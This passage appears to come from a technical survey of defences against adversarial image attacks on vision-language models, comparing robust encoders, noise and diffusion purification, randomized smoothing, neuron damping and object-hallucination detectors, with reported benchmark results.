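The stronger attack is run against several correct captions instead of one, then repeated at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. It lowers FARE's score from 48.6 to 17.9 at the same budget, which shows how much a weak test can overstate a defence's robustness. AdPO, a 2025 method that trains the encoder through preferences between answers, did somewhat better than FARE but was similarly limited under the stronger attack.

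Adversarial training of the whole system works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score on unaltered images from two datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was still close to zero. Updating the robust encoder's weights during this training also lowered the average caption score under the stronger attack, from 43.5 to 35.1.

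Robust encoders make captions of ordinary images slightly worse and do more harm on tasks that need fine detail. With AdvXLCLIP-L, accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 42.9% to 39.0%. On POPE, the best robust version scored 1.6 points below the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues conclude that their training improves the model's grounding in the image, but this is true only in comparison with earlier robust encoders. The gap on POPE is small compared with the effect of the benchmark's scoring rules, so the newest robust encoders probably neither cure ordinary object hallucination nor make it much worse.

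The targeted attacks in both studies optimize the model's output. With perturbations of up to 8/255, they largely succeeded against FARE, but the AdvXLCLIP-L models suppressed them. TokRA and V-Attack alter the patch vectors instead. A robust encoder should make these vectors harder to alter, but FARE's loss protects only one vector for the whole image, so whether FARE also protects individual patches needs to be tested separately.

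### Noise, compression and purification

Changing the image takes much less compute than retraining the model. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before LLaVA processed it. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the noise raised performance under the stronger attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on unaltered images.

This is surprising if the encoder is roughly linear for small changes. With a perturbation δ and noise z, the linear formula gives

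f(x + δ + z) ≈ f(x) + Jδ + Jz

The noise adds its own term but leaves the attacker's term, Jδ, in place, so it can undo an attack only if the encoder responds differently around the altered image than around the original. The measurements fit this explanation. Under noise, the vectors of altered images moved much further than those of unaltered ones, and their average cosine similarity to the original vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For the robust model, this similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little to correct.

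An attacker who expects noise can average the loss over many noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation works on most of them. Noise still helped substantially against this attack, even though the attacker's noise range included the defence's. Malik and colleagues caution that the benefit doesn't extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence. Adding a warning to the prompt that the image might be altered helped only marginally.

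The noise tests measured captions and answers under an untargeted attack. They did not measure natural hallucinations, which noise may well increase. *Beyond Language Priors* treats noisy input as a cause of object hallucination, and VCD relies on the same effect. The effect depends on the amount of noise, so a level that disrupts an attack might still be harmless on ordinary photographs. Testing this would require comparing POPE scores with and without the noise.

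Compression and resizing also discard faint detail, but attackers can prepare for them too. M-Attack's random crops probably help its images survive moderate resizing, and JPEG compression only slightly weakens the transfer attacks on commercial models. TokRA may be more fragile because it depends on exact patch positions, but the TokRA paper doesn't test this.

Purification uses a diffusion model to clean the image. It adds enough noise to cover the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step, ideally leaving a similar picture without the attack. Malik and colleagues report that researchers have tried this on images designed to make VLMs comply with harmful requests. Purification is unlikely to remove a visible misleading cue, such as the banana stem that resembles a knife in one of GHOST's pictures. GHOST makes these pictures by much the same process, but it steers the diffusion model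 towards the false object, so purification without such steering might weaken some cues by chance.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that attackers have broken most defences supported only by experiments. They therefore use noise in a way that comes with a proof.

### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing asks the model the same question about many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image hardly changes the whole collection of noisy copies, so it can't easily overturn a large majority. For two possible answers, the majority answer stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

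R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

Suppose a VLM answers "No" to "Is there a cat?" on all 100 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "No" is at least 93.3%. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

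A radius of 0.75 is very small for a whole image. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a total length of about 9.1. Spread evenly, a length of 0.75 changes each value by only a third of an intensity step (1/255). Even 10,000 unanimous answers would raise the radius only to about 1.6, or 0.7 of a step per value, so the guarantee would still not cover an attack that changes every value by 1/255, the smallest budget in the TokRA experiments. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

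Smoothing guarantees that the majority answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a VLM reports a microwave in every noisy copy of a kitchen that has none, smoothing certifies the hallucination. The guarantee also does not cover the model's answer to a single copy of the image.

A VLM can phrase the same answer in many ways, so Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to group the answers, for example into harmful and harmless ones. They tested the method on LLaVA-1.6 with altered images meant to make it comply with harmful requests. With σ at 0.5, the radius from 100 copies was about half that from 10,000. On four A100 processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

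We can infer little about object hallucination from this success. A model can refuse a harmful request without recognizing anything in the picture, but it can't tell whether a cat is present if noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range has hidden most of the detail. Less noise would keep the cat visible but shrink the guaranteed radius in proportion.

### Damping suspect neurons

Islam and colleagues built a defence, NeuroShield-ViT, from their layer-by-layer study of ViT-B. It compares pairs of original and altered images to find neurons whose influence (activation times gradient) is among the strongest only for the altered image. When the network classifies a new image, the defence multiplies those neurons' activations by a small factor, such as 0.1.

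The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The matching attack comes from the layer-by-layer study, and the other is a standard 100-step attack on the classifier's label.

| Classifier | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Matching attack, before | Matching attack, after | 100-step attack, before | 100-step attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 88.0% | 85.7% | 0% | 71.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
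| ViT-S | 81.5% | 71.0% | 0% | 24.0% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| DeiT-B | 79.0% | 72.7% | 2.4% | 64.3% | 10.0% | 52.3% |

The effect on ViT-B is large and extends beyond the image categories used to find the neurons. When Islam and colleagues chose the neurons using images from a different ten-category collection, accuracy under the matching attack was still 71.0%. The smaller ViT-S recovered much less and lost more accuracy on ordinary images.

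On ViT-B, NeuroShield also beat randomized smoothing, which reached 45.8% under the matching attack, and adversarial training, which reached 5.0%. The second comparison is weak because the adversarial training used only the small set of image pairs collected for NeuroShield, whereas FARE trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers acknowledge that NeuroShield may be limited against new kinds of attack because it depends on neurons chosen in advance. An attacker who knew which neurons were damped could try to exploit others.

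All of these tests used image classifiers, so they don't show whether the method would stop a VLM from reporting a false object. Liu and colleagues did something loosely similar in VLMs, where they reduced natural hallucinations by scaling down a few internal components. But the components differ, and neither experiment tested its components on the other kind of error.

### Remedies designed for natural hallucinations

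The decoding methods OPERA and VCD are among the few remedies for natural hallucination that researchers have tested under attack. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one POPE comparison in which OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 79.7 to 83.7 and VCD raised it to 84.5. However, neither method prevented the attention-sink attack from increasing hallucination. The benefits of fine-tuning on DASH or GHOST images were measured on tests such as POPE and DASH-B, not under pixel attacks.

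*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) has the model check its own answer. The method calculates an uncertainty score from uncertain word choices, scattered attention, disagreement between repeated answers, and hedging words such as "possibly". If the score exceeds 0.3, the system enlarges parts of the image that received little attention and asks the model whether the object is visible there.

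On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered the hallucination rate by 9.8 percentage points and raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial split by 4.7 points. That split asks harder questions about unaltered images. Under a pixel attack, the outcome would depend on whether the false answer raised the uncertainty score and whether the perturbation survived the enlargement.

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (2025) evaluates a remedy on natural hallucinations, using POPE and CHAIR, and on induced ones, using images altered by an untargeted attack. Such an attack only disrupts the model's perception, so even a good result wouldn't show that the remedy removes a hallucinated object the attacker chose.

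### Detectors that rely on a word's position

A detector only has to flag a hallucination, not correct it. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen and colleagues compared seven detectors on captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented object higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for guessing.

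They also tried a baseline that scores each object only by how late its name appears in the caption, using neither the image nor the caption's content.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Score change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | How improbable the word was | 70.3% | – |
| Entropy | How uncertain the choice of word was | 71.9% | – |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly the image tokens suggest the object | 76.2% | – |
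| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word's vector and the image patches | 73.2% | 20% |
| GLSim | Similarity to the image patches and to the end of the prompt | 79.5% | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 81.3% | 93% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to earlier words in the caption | 81.2% | 98% |
| Position baseline | Place in the caption | 79.7% | – |

Dividing an object's position in the caption by the caption's length raised the baseline to 80.5%, less than one point below the best detector. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so a detector can do well without checking whether the objects are in the picture.

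The last column comes from an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Chen and colleagues deleted all the sentences before an object's name, which moved the name to an earlier position, and measured how far each detector's score fell. Deletion also removes information, so they ran a control that replaced the sentences with filler unrelated to the image. Position explains almost all of the change for SVAR and PAS, the two detectors based on attention.

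They then replaced the photograph with a blank grey image but kept the caption. A detector that relies on the image should do no better than chance in this test. Internal Confidence and the two detectors based on word probabilities fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS on LLaVA-1.5-13B performed almost as well as before. On some other VLMs, the attention-based detectors responded to both the image and position.

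Changing the prompt alone made the position cue fail. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, invented objects appeared earlier. SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance and performed worse than the three detectors that compare internal vectors.

Chen and colleagues found that combining detectors improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to performance on the rarer invented objects. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone scored 0.51, and position combined with all seven detectors scored 0.71. Adding SVAR and PAS to position barely changed the score, but adding each of the other groups of detectors improved it.

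Apart from the blank-image test, these experiments used unaltered photographs, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to attacks. The five detectors that use internal signals were clearly better than word probabilities only for hallucinations that persisted with a blank image. They had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image, which are the kind a representation attack causes. TokRA also replaces the main object, which a caption usually mentions first, so a detector that relies on position would tend to rate the false object as safe. Internal Confidence might fail because the attack may put evidence for the false object into the image tokens.

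A detector trained on many signals may depend less on any one of them. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) trains a small network on how attention changes between adjacent layers (31 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B) and on the object's probability before and after masking. The paper tests the detector on POPE and the photograph collection Pascal VOC, so its results also concern natural hallucinations.

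### One detector tested on both kinds of error

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector on natural hallucinations and on adversarial images. A VLM's last layer combines thousands of internal features into a score for each possible word. The researchers treat each feature as evidence for or against each output, and calculate two quantities from this evidence.

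Conflict is high when an output has both strong support and strong opposition. An output with support of 0.8 and opposition of 0.7 adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the total conflict, but with opposition of 0.1 it adds 0.08. Ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any output. An output with no evidence against it adds 1 to the total ignorance, and one with an evidence weight of 3 against it adds e⁻³, or about 0.05.

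The natural cases came from POPE and R-Bench, a test of relations between objects. The adversarial cases were 400 yes-or-no questions about images altered by two published attacks. For each set, the table shows AUROC, which measures how well the detector scored wrong answers above correct ones.

| Model | Natural, conflict | Natural, ignorance | Adversarial, conflict | Adversarial, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
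| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 77.4% | 71.6% | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.2% | 59.1% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.1% | 76.8% | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| MoF-Models-7B | 85.5% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 99.9% |
| Average | 76.1% | 65.7% | 83.6% | 86.1% |

Conflict helps detect both natural and induced hallucinations on three of the four models. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's predictions is slight on natural hallucinations, where entropy averaged 74.2%, and much larger on adversarial images, where entropy averaged only 67.4%.

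The near-perfect ignorance scores call for caution. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and MoF-Models-7B answered only 20.8% and 23.6% of the adversarial questions correctly, far below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced set. Perhaps most of the questions had the same right answer. If that answer was "Yes", nearly every error was a "No", meaning the model missed an object rather than inventing one. A detector could then do very well just by responding to which word the model produced.

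Huang and colleagues also found that, in some layers of InternVL2.5, the distributions of conflict and ignorance for adversarial cases were clearly different from those for the other kinds of error. Induced and natural errors might therefore leave different traces inside the model. But the natural cases were multiple-choice questions and the adversarial ones were yes-or-no questions, so the format could account for some of the difference.

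Other detectors flag altered images rather than wrong answers. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares an image with a range of general text prompts and records the pattern of responses and how stable it is when the image changes slightly. A small classifier then decides whether the pattern looks adversarial. The detector worked best on attacks it had trained on but remained useful on unfamiliar ones, and the researchers also tested it against attackers who took it into account. An unaltered photograph from DASH contains no perturbation, so a detector like this could work perfectly and still let the photograph through to a model that will misdescribe it.
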